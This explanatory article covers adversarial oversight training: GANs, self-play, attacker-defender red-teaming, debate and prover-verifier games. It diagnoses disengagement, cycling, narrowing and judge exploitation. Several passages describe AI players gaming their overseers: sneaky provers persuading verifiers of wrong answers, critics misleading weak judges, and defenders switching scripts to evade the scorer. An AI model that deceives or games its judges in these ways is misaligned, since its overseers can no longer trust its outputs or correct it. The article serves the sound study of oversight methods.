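# When the adversary stops being useful in self-play oversight schemes

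## What the adversary is for and how it can fail

Several methods of training AI systems set one model against another, so that the second exposes mistakes the first still makes. Developers use these methods mainly where people cannot easily check the first model's work.

In a simple case, one language model, the solver, writes solutions to mathematics problems. A second model, the critic, reads each solution and argues that it contains an error. A judge, which may be a person or a third model, decides whether the objection holds. Training then pushes the solver towards solutions that survive and the critic towards objections that succeed. At first the critic wins often and the solver improves. After some weeks the critic finds nothing. The solver may have stopped making mistakes, or it may be making mistakes that this critic never learned to look for or can no longer catch. The record would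 show no successful objections in any of these cases.

The solver here is the *learner*, the player that the training is meant to improve. The critic is the *adversary*, the player that earns reward for exposing or causing the learner's errors. The *judge* is whatever decides who won a round, which can be a model, a person or a program. The *oversight signal* is the information about the learner's errors that the contest turns into training updates. A *stale signal* is one that no longer reveals errors the learner still makes. The signal is not stale if the critic finds no errors because the solver has none left.

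### Rewards, games and equilibria

Most of these schemes use reinforcement learning. A model produces many outputs and receives a number for each one (the reward), and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires a way to score outputs, but no examples of right answers. Co-training means updating the learner and the adversary in the same run, either together or in turns.

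In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to one of the schemes below, treats this as the simplest version of the game and of interest mostly because it is easy to analyse. Real training runs often depart from it. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, train a model to resist harmful requests and also reward it for helpful answers to harmless ones. Without the second reward, the model could win by refusing everything.

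A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given fixed opponent. For example, paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock. Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent could gain against a fixed player. It is highest for a player who always picks rock, and zero for one who picks rock, paper or scissors with equal probability. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, knowing that the other will play a best response to it.

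Designers hope that training will end at an equilibrium, because a learner there withstands the best adversary, not just the current one. But some equilibria are worthless. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a game in which one network tries to persuade another, and points out that a listener that ignores the persuader altogether can be part of a Nash equilibrium. Neither side can start a useful exchange on its own. Training large neural networks is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium at all.

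### The schemes and their players

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A generator turns random noise into samples, such as images. A discriminator looks at a sample and estimates the probability that it came from the real data. They compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both players act on one quantity,

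V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real sample, G(z) is a generated one, D is the discriminator's estimate and E is an average. The discriminator's training raises V and the generator's training lowers it.

In self-play, a program improves by playing a game against copies of itself, and the rules of the game determine who won. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, became stronger than any human this way.

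Attacker-defender training applies the idea to safety. An attacker writes prompts meant to get a harmful answer from a defender, and a judge model scores the reply. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays both roles. Bullwinkel and colleagues use two models and freeze one while training the other.

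*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a zero-sum game between two models. Each model states an answer to a question, then they take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving et al. say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope that in every equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. To save human time, they suggest training a model to predict the human's verdict and letting it judge most debates.

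Prover-verifier games borrow from the theory of proofs. In Anil and colleagues' version, a powerful prover always argues for the answer "yes", while a weaker verifier earns reward for giving the correct answer. The prover therefore helps when "yes" is right and deceives when it is wrong. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to written solutions of school mathematics problems. One language model plays two prover roles and earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. A smaller verifier learns from both kinds of solution to predict which are correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) splits the helpful prover into two models, a solver whose only objective is correctness and a translator that puts the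 solution into a form the verifier can check.

| Scheme | Learner | Adversary | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | Generator | Discriminator | The known origin of each sample, real or generated |
| Self-play in games | The current player | A copy of that player | The rules of the game |
| Attacker-defender training | Defender | Attacker | A model that scores harm, and often refusals too |
| Debate | Each debater, above all in the answer it gives | The opposing debater or critic | A human, or a model that predicts the human's verdict |
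| Prover-verifier game | Verifier, and with it the helpful prover | Sneaky prover | The known correct answers |

The last row can be confusing. The verifier judges solutions, but it is also being trained, and only the answer key determines whether the sneaky prover has caused an error.

The schemes differ most in their judges. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as a debate with the rules of Go in place of the human judge, and they take confidence from its strength. That seems fair as evidence about the players. But no argument can change the score in Go, so AlphaZero's strength is weaker evidence about contests whose judge can be persuaded.

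### What a useful adversary supplies

The errors the adversary exposes have to be real. If it persuades the judge to reject a correct solution, the training update moves the solver away from correct work.

They also have to vary. A solver that only ever hears about arithmetic slips gets no direct pressure to stop dividing by zero.

And the adversary has to succeed some of the time without succeeding always. The reason is easiest to see in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method for language models. It samples a group of outputs for the same task and scores each against the group's average:

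A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε),

where r is the output's reward and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An output with positive A becomes more likely, one with negative A less likely. If all the attacks in a group succeed, or all fail, every r equals the mean and every A is zero. Such a group says nothing about which attack was better, and Bullwinkel and colleagues let it contribute no gradient, meaning no push on the model in any direction.

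An adversary that rarely succeeds can lose much of its training signal. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) samples 16 attacks for each harmful request. If each attack had an independent 1% chance of success, about 85% of these groups would contain no successes and so provide no training signal. At a 50% chance, only about one group in 33,000 would be all successes or all failures.

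This lesson predates language models. In competitive coevolution, programmers breed two populations, one of candidate solutions and one of tests, and score each by its results against the other. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) traces the approach to Hillis, who in 1990 bred hard-to-sort lists alongside the procedures for sorting them. It also describes a later scheme that gave the highest reward to tests the other side got right half the time. *Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003) argues that a test that occasionally loses separates good opponents from bad ones, unlike one that beats everybody.

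However, an even win rate does not prove that the training is working. If the judge chose winners at random, each player would win about 50% of the time, and both would be training on noise.

### Five faults

*Disengagement* means that one side wins or loses every round, so the results no longer distinguish better play from worse. For example, all the critic's objections fail, whether sharp or silly. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) counts it as disengagement both when opponents are too weak to give any reason to adapt and when they are too strong to allow any progress. In an evolving population, random mutation then continues without selection, and Cartlidge and Bullock warn that near-optimal populations are likely to degenerate. A judge that gives everything the same verdict has a similar effect. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a model that grades its own work and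 ends up always approving it, and *CoVerRL* (2026) reports the reverse in a rival method, whose verifier came to reject every solution.

In *cycling*, the players keep changing strategy but return to earlier ones, without lasting progress. The critic might move from arithmetic slips to missing cases and back again, while the solver fixes whichever is under attack and lets the other return. Each player earns reward only against its current opponent, so it can lose skills that opponent does not test. Irving and colleagues foresaw a version of this for debate, in which the debaters learn honesty, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to an opponent that happens to become dishonest. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) observes that such a cycle can give the impression of competition while neither population improves.

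*Narrowing* is the fault in which the adversary's attacks become increasingly similar, even while they succeed. In Tava's experiment, the attacks on any one request grew more alike over training as their success rate rose. An attacker rewarded only for success has no reason to look for a second weakness once it can exploit the first. The defender then sees fewer kinds of failure. Once it has fixed that first weakness, the attacker may have little else to try, which can look like victory for the defender.

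An adversary can also win by misleading the judge. A critic might learn that harsh, confident language gets a weak judge to reject correct solutions, and it would score well even though its criticisms were wrong. The learner can exploit the judge too. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the defender's reward to zero when it answers an English request largely in a non-Latin script, because changing languages is an easy way to evade the scorer. When the judge is also learning, it and the model it scores may come to share a mistake. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, warns that a generator and its grader can converge on conventions that are consistent with each other but wrong by any outside standard.

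The last fault is *being recognisable by style alone*. Suppose the sneaky prover always writes in long numbered steps and the helpful prover in short paragraphs. The verifier can then sort right from wrong almost perfectly by layout, without checking any mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues call this separation, and suspect that samples from fully separated provers do nothing to make the verifier more robust. The fault is hard to notice because the verifier's accuracy goes up. Something similar can happen when the adversary does the recognising. In *TraceForge* (2026), a critic learns to tell real reasoning traces from generated ones. One such critic fitted shortcuts within a few hundred training steps, scored well on pairs it had not seen, and gave the generator nothing to learn from.

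### Silence from a sound learner

An adversary can also stop producing convincing falsehoods because the training worked. Kirchner and colleagues call a verifier sound if it rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same model class could produce. The sneaky prover could not convince such a verifier of an incorrect solution, however well it was trained.

Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for attacker and defender. If the two reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every possible prompt is safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero, so the defender can always get at least zero by refusing everything, and it must do at least that well at equilibrium. The attacker is already playing its best response, so no other prompt could push the defender's score lower. But "safe" here means a score of zero or more from the reward model that acts as judge,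 so a harmful answer would count as safe if the model gave it such a score. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a perfect equilibrium may be hard to reach in practice.

GANs show most exactly why silence is hard to read. For a fixed generator, Goodfellow and colleagues derive the best possible discriminator:

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)),

where p_data and p_g are the probabilities of sample x under the real data and under the generator. When the generator matches the data perfectly the two are equal, and D* is one half everywhere. The police can only guess, because the counterfeits have become as good as the money. That conclusion holds for the best possible discriminator, though, and a training run has only the one it happened to produce. A discriminator that has learned nothing can also answer one half to every sample, so its output alone cannot settle the matter, and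 whoever runs the scheme needs a test from outside the contest, such as training a new opponent against the frozen learner.

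## Checking whether one side wins every round

A discriminator that outputs one half for every sample gives the generator no signal for improving. A discriminator that classifies every sample correctly can be just as useless, as can a critic whose objections all fail or an attacker whose attacks all succeed. When this happens, both sides still receive rewards, but the rewards no longer depend on how well they play.

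### A discriminator that is never wrong

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) points out that a GAN's generator gets worse updates as the discriminator improves, and explains this mostly through geometry. Training the discriminator as close to perfection as possible before each small generator update therefore does not work, although one would expect a better discriminator to help the generator learn.

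The training algorithm computes how the discriminator's estimate D(x) would change if a generated sample x changed slightly, then adjusts the generator so that its samples move in the direction that raises D. If D is flat around a sample, no direction raises it, so the generator can't learn from that sample.

An image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours is a point in a space of 12,288 dimensions. A generator that starts from 100 random numbers can reach only a thin sheet of at most 100 dimensions in that space, and there is good evidence that real images also lie close to a thin sheet. Two such sheets barely overlap, just as two curves drawn on paper may cross at a few points, but any stretch they shared would separate if one curve moved slightly. So there is a discriminator that outputs 1 on practically every real image and 0 on practically every generated one. Its output is also constant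 in a small region around almost every sample, so its slope there is zero, and a fake that the generator has slightly improved still gets exactly 0.

Real discriminators only approximate this one. Arjovsky and Bottou therefore prove a bound for a discriminator D that is within ε of the perfect one, in both its values and its slopes. Under the original loss, the size of the generator's gradient is less than

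M · ε / (1 − ε),

where M measures how strongly the generated samples respond to the generator's weights. At ε = 0.001 the bound is about a thousandth of M. The developer faces an unpleasant choice, because a poor discriminator gives inaccurate updates and an excellent one gives almost none.

"Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks" (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) describes an experiment in which a standard convolutional GAN was trained for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data. The generator was then frozen, and a new discriminator was trained against it from scratch. The new discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 steps, even after 25 passes, when the generator's samples looked remarkably good. Over 4,000 steps of discriminator training, the generator's gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude.

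### What the choice of loss changes

Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed that the gradient could fade, and they proposed a different loss for the generator. The comparison is easiest in terms of the discriminator's *logit*, the raw number a that the network computes before squeezing it into a probability:

D = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)).

The original generator loss is log(1 − D), and its slope in the logit a is −D. The alternative is −log D, with slope −(1 − D). Both losses fall as the logit rises, so both push the generator to make fakes look more real. Their slopes are equal at D = 0.5. When the discriminator gives a fake a 0.001 chance of being real, which corresponds to a logit of about −6.9, the slope of the original loss is only 0.001 in size, while that of the alternative is 0.999. The original loss is called *saturating* because it goes flat where the fakes are least convincing,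 and the alternative is called *non-saturating* because it stays steep there.

This settles how strong the gradient is, but not whether it points in a useful direction. The slope of −log D with respect to the sample is minus the slope of D divided by D. Near a perfect discriminator, both D and its slope are close to zero, so the result is mostly the ratio of two small errors. Arjovsky and Bottou model these errors as independent random noise and show that the generator's update then follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that averaging over more samples does not steady it. They concede that independence is too strong an assumption. But in their experiments, the gradients under this loss did grow larger and noisier as the discriminator trained, except where the GAN had already converged, and steps along them made the samples visibly worse.

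The non-saturating loss has another oddity. When the two distributions do overlap and the discriminator is the best possible one, Arjovsky and Bottou show that a generator step reduces

KL(p_g ‖ p_data) − 2 · JSD(p_g ‖ p_data).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) and Jensen–Shannon (JSD) divergences both measure how far apart two distributions are. The JSD term has the wrong sign here, so that part of the update pushes the generator away from the data. The KL term penalizes implausible samples heavily but leaving out whole kinds of real ones very little, so a generator can do well with a few convincing images.

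Another approach is to change what the discriminator measures. When the real and generated distributions don't overlap, the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum, log 2, however far apart they are, whereas the *Wasserstein distance* depends on how far apart they are. If each distribution is pictured as a heap of earth, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves. If all the real data is at the point 0 and all the generated data is at θ, the Wasserstein distance is |θ|, which shrinks steadily as the generated data approaches the real data.

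Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou turned this into a training method in *Wasserstein GAN* (2017). The discriminator, which they call a critic, outputs an unrestricted score f(x) in place of a probability. Its training raises

E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))],

the gap between the average scores of real and generated samples, but f may never be steeper than 1. The largest gap that any such f can reach equals the Wasserstein distance. In the example with two points, the best critic is a straight ramp of slope 1 running from the fake up to the real data. A fake ten units away gets the same push as one that is one unit away, and it gets it in the right direction. A critic of this kind improves as a teacher when it trains for longer. Without the limit on steepness it could widen the gap for ever just by multiplying its scores.

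The guarantee holds for the best critic, but real runs update the critic only a few times before the generator moves again. To see what can go wrong in the two-point example, let the critic be f(x) = wx. Its training raises f(0) − f(θ) = −wθ, so w changes at the rate −θ. The generator's training raises f(θ) = wθ, so θ changes at the rate w. If both move together in small steps, θ² + w² stays constant, and the fake swings back and forth past the real data and never settles there. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) uses an example of this kind to prove that Wasserstein GANs need not converge when the critic gets a limited number of updates per generator step. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail* (Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues, 2021) argues that the loss these networks compute in practice is not even a meaningful approximation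 of the Wasserstein distance. A falling critic loss is therefore rather weak evidence that the fakes are getting closer to the data.

Developers can also keep the generator's gradient from vanishing by weakening the discriminator, for instance by adding noise to its inputs. However, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), a survey, warns that training then becomes highly sensitive to the kind of noise used.

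### The counting-ones game

The problem can also arise without gradients. Programmers who breed competing populations ran into it too. The counting-ones game is about the simplest contest that shows it, and *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) traces that game to Watson and Pollack.

Each player is a string of 100 bits, all 0 at the start. In a round between two strings, the one with more 1s wins. A population of 25 learners plays against a population of 25 adversaries. Every player meets five random opponents and scores a point for a win and half a point for a draw, and high scorers have more offspring. Each bit of an offspring has a 3% chance of mutating. The breeding program uses only the scores. The experimenter can also count the 1s to learn how good each player really is, but nobody has such a direct measure of quality for a language model's arguments.

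When a bit mutates in a learner, it becomes 1 or 0 with equal probability. In an adversary, it becomes 1 with a higher probability, called the bias. The bias represents any built-in advantage. For example, when programmers evolve sorting procedures against lists, lists that are hard to sort are easier to find at first than procedures that sort well.

The populations disengage when every adversary beats every learner. A learner with 60 ones and a learner with 45 then both score zero and are equally likely to reproduce. Without selection, the learners drift towards 50 ones, however many they had before.

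At a bias of 0.75, a typical run in Cartlidge's thesis came close to the maximum of 100 between generations 100 and 150. The populations then disengaged for about 25 generations, recovered, and disengaged again from generation 250 until generation 500, when a chance series of mutations brought them back into contact. At a bias of 0.9, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and stayed disengaged. Cartlidge also ran the game 50 times at each of many settings, for 600 generations each. The average number of disengaged generations rose with the bias, and rose faster when mutation was more frequent or selection among the adversaries was stronger.

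The learners can also be the disadvantaged side. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge gave adversaries a bias of 0.75 and learners 0.25, with a much lower mutation rate. Both populations climbed to about 50 ones by generation 150. The adversaries then pulled ahead, and the two sides drifted to about 75 and 25 ones, too far apart to meet again by chance. When both sides had a bias of 0.5, both reached 100 ones.

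*Learning lessons from the common cold* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2002) used an earlier version of the game, which gave each adversary extra strings instead of a mutation bias. A position counted as a 1 if any of the adversary's strings had a 1 there. With two strings, an adversary gets 75 ones on average by chance alone, and one side won every round for long periods. A moderate increase to 87.5, from adding a third string, made this happen immediately and permanently.

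Ordinary selection makes this worse. Suppose nearly all the adversaries beat every opponent and a few sometimes lose. Those few are the useful ones, but they have the lowest scores, so they leave the fewest offspring and become even rarer in the next generation. The same thing happens if every adversary has been winning and one then loses a round by chance. That adversary is the least likely to reproduce, and Cartlidge expects the adversaries to go back to winning every round in the next generation.

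Larger populations and more opponents per player make disengagement less likely but don't eliminate it. Drawing opponents at random helps little. Cartlidge evolved learners against new random strings each generation, with the number of 1s spread evenly over the whole range, and the learners stayed at around 60 ones, just 10 more than drift alone would produce. Only the few opponents near the learners' own level could distinguish better learners from worse ones, because most were far too strong or far too weak.

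A built-in advantage in the task is only one cause of this fault. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) calls it detachment and also lists mismatched rates of evolution among the common triggers. Something similar can happen to two neural networks if one gets more updates than the other.

### Groups of attempts with equal rewards

Language models trained with GRPO lose their signal in a more abrupt way, since a group with equal rewards produces no update at all. If each of n attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of such a group is

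pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that all succeed and the second the chance that all fail. With 16 attempts, the group size in Tava's red-teaming experiment, the results are:

| Success rate of an attempt | Chance that all 16 rewards are equal | Useful groups in a batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00003 | 64 |
| 0.04 | 0.52 | 31 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 10 |

The formula is symmetrical, so an attacker that succeeds 99% of the time wastes as many groups as one that succeeds 1% of the time. Larger groups reduce this waste but require more attempts. At a 1% success rate, each group needs 69 attempts to bring the wasted share down to half.

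These figures assume that all requests are equally hard. They never are, and the variation increases the wasted share. Suppose attacks succeed 8% of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half. The average is still 4%, but the wasted share rises from 52% to 63%. In the extreme case, attacks always succeed on half of the requests and always fail on the rest. The logged average success rate is then an ideal 50%, but no group produces an update.

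The groups that do produce updates also need care. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, normalisation gives it an advantage of nearly 4, and each failure about −0.25. Training therefore depends heavily on a few rare successes, and on the judge identifying them correctly. If 1% of attacks really succeed and the judge also mistakes 1% of the failures for successes, about half of the rewarded attacks are failures, and they are reinforced as strongly as the real successes.

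A judge that gives graded scores rarely produces exact ties, but this doesn't solve the problem, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, however small it is. If eight attempts score 0.500 and eight score 0.502, their advantages are about −1 and +1, the same as for eight clear failures and eight clear successes. If the difference of 0.002 is only noise in the judge, the model gets a full-sized update in a random direction. The non-saturating loss had a similar problem, since dividing a small error by another small number also made a large step.

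A group with equal rewards can still change the model. Many set-ups add a KL penalty, which keeps a model's outputs close to those of a reference model. If the penalty is a separate term in the loss, it still acts when all the advantages are zero. An attacker that goes long enough without winning would then drift back towards the model it started from and lose attacks it had learned. Mutation had this effect in the breeding experiments.

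### What the logs show

Whoever runs the scheme can usually read the fault from numbers that the training code already computes.

| Reading | Evenly matched players | One side wins every round |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator loss, with the terms for real and generated samples added | About 1.39 (2 log 2) | Close to 0 |
| Difference between the two populations' average scores | Close to 0 | 1 |
| Share of GRPO groups with equal rewards | Close to 0 if requests are similarly hard | Close to 1 |

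Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge compute the difference in average scores between the two sides every generation and use it to trigger their remedy, which has almost no effect while the difference is below about 0.3. For a GAN, the size of the generator's gradient is worth tracking alongside the discriminator's loss. When the discriminator gets too far ahead, the gradient shrinks toward zero under the saturating loss, but grows and becomes erratic under the non-saturating loss.

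Averages can miss this fault. Cartlidge describes a game in which one population produces coin tosses and another predicts them. If half of the predictors always call heads and half always call tails, each is right about 50% of the time against a fair coin. The contest looks balanced, but every predictor has the same score and would lose every round to a coin that always landed the other way. The spread of scores within each population therefore matters more than the average. For GRPO, this means the number of equal-reward groups matters more than the success rate.

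False alarms are also common. A GAN's discriminator can reach perfect accuracy even when the samples look very good, as Arjovsky and Bottou's new discriminators did. This also limits what we can learn by training a new opponent against a frozen learner. In a GAN, such an opponent may win only because the fakes differ from real images in some minute way, so its win is weak evidence that the fakes are bad.

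The learner may also have stopped making mistakes. Once every sorting procedure in a population sorts every list, all lists score zero, and Cartlidge counts this as a kind of disengagement that the programmer welcomes. It may not last, because the lists are now free to drift and will probably become easier, and a procedure that develops a fault can then go unpenalized. A defender that has become safe might deteriorate in the same way if training continues against an attacker that is losing its skill.

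Bad luck in sampling is the easiest false alarm to check for. Cartlidge distinguishes players who would score the same against any current opponents from players who happened to do so against the few they met. In language-model training, 16 tries of an attack that works 1% of the time will usually all fail. It takes about 300 independent failures on the same request to rule out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Running that many attempts on every request in a training set would take a lot of compute, but it is practical for a sample of those where every attack failed. If some attacks then succeed, the run may only need larger groups.

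## Checking whether the players are going in circles

The learner may be no better than it was a thousand steps earlier, even when both sides are winning some rounds. Such a contest looks healthier than one in which the same side always wins, because the rewards vary and both models keep getting updates. Each update can be a real improvement against the current opponent without making the learner better overall.

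### A game with one number on each side

Suppose one player picks a number x, the other picks a number y, and the score is the product xy. The first player wants a low score and the second a high one. The only equilibrium is x = 0 and y = 0.

Both players learn by taking small steps in whichever direction improves their own result. The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both move at the same moment with steps of size h, then

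x_new = x − h·y and y_new = y + h·x.

Squaring both and adding them gives

x_new² + y_new² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²).

At h = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 1.005, at every step. After 100 steps the players are about 1.64 times as far from it as when they started, even though each always moved in the direction that was better against the opponent's current number.

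The players spiral outward. From x = 1 and y = 0, a full turn takes about 63 steps. The score changes sign about every 16 steps, so each player is ahead half the time and the contest looks close in the log. Meanwhile, both players become more exploitable. An opponent free to choose any y up to some limit would pick the largest one with the same sign as x and win an amount proportional to the size of x. The peak size of x grows by about 37% with each full turn.

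Smaller steps slow the spiral's widening but don't stop it. At h = 0.01 it widens by only 3% per turn, and each turn takes about 630 steps. If the players alternate, so that y responds to the x that has just moved, x² + y² − h·xy stays exactly constant, so the players go round the same loop for ever instead of spiralling outwards.

The earlier example of a Wasserstein critic with slope w and a fake at the point θ is this same game. Mescheder and colleagues call it the Dirac-GAN, after the mathematical name for a distribution with all its probability at one point. They study it in a more general form,

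L = f(wθ) + f(0),

where the function f depends on the type of GAN. With f(t) = t, the generator and discriminator play the product game. With f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)), they play the original GAN game.

Mescheder and colleagues prove that under simultaneous updates, the players move away from equilibrium at every learning rate h, from every starting point except the equilibrium itself. Near the equilibrium, their distance from it grows by a factor of √(1 + h²f′(0)²) per update. The slope f′(0) is 1 in the product game and one half under the original GAN loss, so the original GAN spirals outward more slowly. For alternating updates, the proof does not rule out very slow convergence, but in their experiments the players circled in stable orbits. Letting the discriminator learn at a different speed did not help.

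The discriminator's slope keeps steepening while the fake is on one side of the real data. The slope is therefore steepest when the fake reaches the real data, and nothing flattens it at that moment, so the fake overshoots. Even a fake that starts exactly on the real data gets pushed away if the discriminator has any slope there.

Not every GAN goes in circles. Mescheder and colleagues cite earlier proofs that training converges near the equilibrium when both distributions are spread smoothly through the whole space. Training can fail to converge when the data lie on thin sheets, as images probably do. They also prove that some remedies work near the equilibrium, such as adding noise to the samples or penalising steep discriminator slopes. In the product game, such a penalty shrinks y a little at each step. If the step size is 0.1 and y loses a tenth of its value at every step, the distance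 from the equilibrium falls to about 1% of its starting value within 100 steps. But training still failed to converge in this example with other popular ways of stabilising a GAN, including the usual version of the Wasserstein GAN with its own slope penalty.

### Transitive and cyclic strength

Strength is *transitive* when players can be ranked so that the higher-ranked one tends to win. It is *cyclic* in rock-paper-scissors, which allows no such ranking because rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock.

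*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proves that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. A game is transitive if every player v has a rating f(v), and its result against w is f(v) − f(w). Any change that improves a player's result against one opponent then improves it against all of them, so the choice of training opponent doesn't affect which player is best. A game is cyclic if each player's results average zero over all opponents, so wins against some opponents are offset by losses to others.

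For example, three saved checkpoints of a debater, A, B and C, might have average margins over a 50% win rate of 10, 0 and −10 percentage points, counting each checkpoint's game against itself as a tie. These averages are the ratings, and the cyclic part is whatever they don't explain in the win rates between checkpoints.

| Match | Actual win rate of the first player | Win rate from the ratings | Cyclic part |
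|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| B against C | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| C against A | 60% | 30% | 30 points |

A has the highest rating and C the lowest, yet C usually beats A. Self-play could go from C to B to A and back to C, with each new model beating the one before it. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, self-play relies on the assumption that a model that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier ones.

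Ratings can make this look like steady progress. The Elo system, used in chess, turns a 90% win rate into a lead of about 382 points and a 60% win rate into about 70. A developer who rates each new checkpoint only by its games against the previous one would therefore add about 834 points per lap, even though the lap ends with the same model it started with. Having all three play each other equally often removes this false gain, but a single number per player still can't represent C's wins over A. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock, one who always chooses paper and one who always chooses scissors would all get the same rating, so Elo would predict an even chance in matches whose results are certain.

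A win rate against the current opponent has the opposite fault. It can stay flat whether the learner and the adversary improve equally fast, neither improves, or both get worse.

The match between C and A, two checkpoints that never met in training, reveals the cycle here. A cross-play matrix, which records results for every saved adversary against every saved learner, would include such matches, but it covers only saved players. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a player that appears to be beaten may belong to a cycle that is only partly visible. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was better.

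These definitions require both players to choose from the same set of strategies, as in Go, which rules out GANs. A critic and a solver have different roles, so the exact split into two parts doesn't apply directly to them. Players with different roles can still go in circles, as they do in the product game.

### Where in the range of skill cycles are thickest

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents transitive strength, and width represents the amount of cycling among players of about that strength. The top is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everyone. It is widest at medium skill, where many styles of play counter one another, and narrows again towards perfect play.

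Some games can be proved to contain long cycles of strategies. Suppose each player can use its early moves to signal an identification number while either player can still win. A programmer could then write strategies that read each other's numbers and win or lose according to any table, including one that forms a single long cycle. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits of such signalling, enough for any table of 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

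Nobody would play these strategies in earnest, and the proof doesn't cover the narrow ends, which Czarnecki and colleagues studied by sampling. They built about 1,000 players for each of several games by varying the depth and random seed of standard search programs, including some players that tried to lose. They then computed the equilibrium mixture of strategies, set aside the players in it, and repeated this with the rest. The groups set aside were largest at middling strength in all the real games. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 games of Chinese chess between people, and gives an example of a cycle among the training checkpoints of a program that learned by self-play.

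If oversight contests have this spinning-top shape, cycling should be worst partway through training and fade as both players get stronger. Starting from a capable model would help, since it would skip some of the widest part. But not every game has this shape. In Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing forces between battlefields, the groups kept growing as skill increased. In an artificial game that Balduzzi and colleagues designed to be purely cyclic, simulated training went in circles no matter how many past players it kept. In most of the real games, it reached the best strategy once it kept enough of them. Czarnecki and colleagues think games have the spinning-top shape because people want practice to improve their results. Nobody chose the contest between a critic and a solver for that reason, so it could resemble Blotto as easily as Go.

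### Predators and prey

*Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* calls cycling between competing populations a *mediocre stable state*. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, show how four strategies are enough to produce one. Predators use strategy A, which works against the prey's strategy B. The prey switch to C, which is genetically close to B and defeats A. The predators switch to D, which is close to A and defeats C. But B defeats D, so the prey return to B and the predators then return to A, even though every switch was an improvement against the opponents at the time.

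Simione and Nolfi separate three kinds of progress:

- *Local* progress is improvement against current opponents.
- *Historical* progress is improvement against earlier opponents too.
- *Global* progress is improvement against opponents in general, including ones the player has never met.

To test for all three, they evolved the neural networks controlling 80 predators and 80 prey, all simulated wheeled robots, for 150,000 generations. In the plain version, every robot competed against all 80 opponents. The populations kept changing until the end, but the tests showed no historical or global progress. Late robots did no better against opponents from much earlier generations than against current ones.

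In another version, ten robots at a time evolved against ten selected opponents for 100 generations. The program then tested the robots against all 80 opponents and kept the best performers, which filtered out robots that had improved against the ten but got worse against the rest. With this filter, predators still showed significant global gains at generation 80,000 and prey at generation 120,000. A simpler variant, which kept the filter but used a less careful method to select varied opponents, did nearly as well, with gains up to generation 90,000 for predators and 110,000 for prey.

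These results come from five runs per version. The plain version lacked both the filter and the small training groups, so the experiment doesn't show how much the filter achieved by itself. The closest equivalent in an oversight scheme would be to hold some adversaries out of training and discard learner updates that improve performance against the training adversaries but worsen it against the held-out ones. Simione and Nolfi consider adding past champions as opponents (a hall of fame) insufficient, because it ensures historical progress but not global progress.

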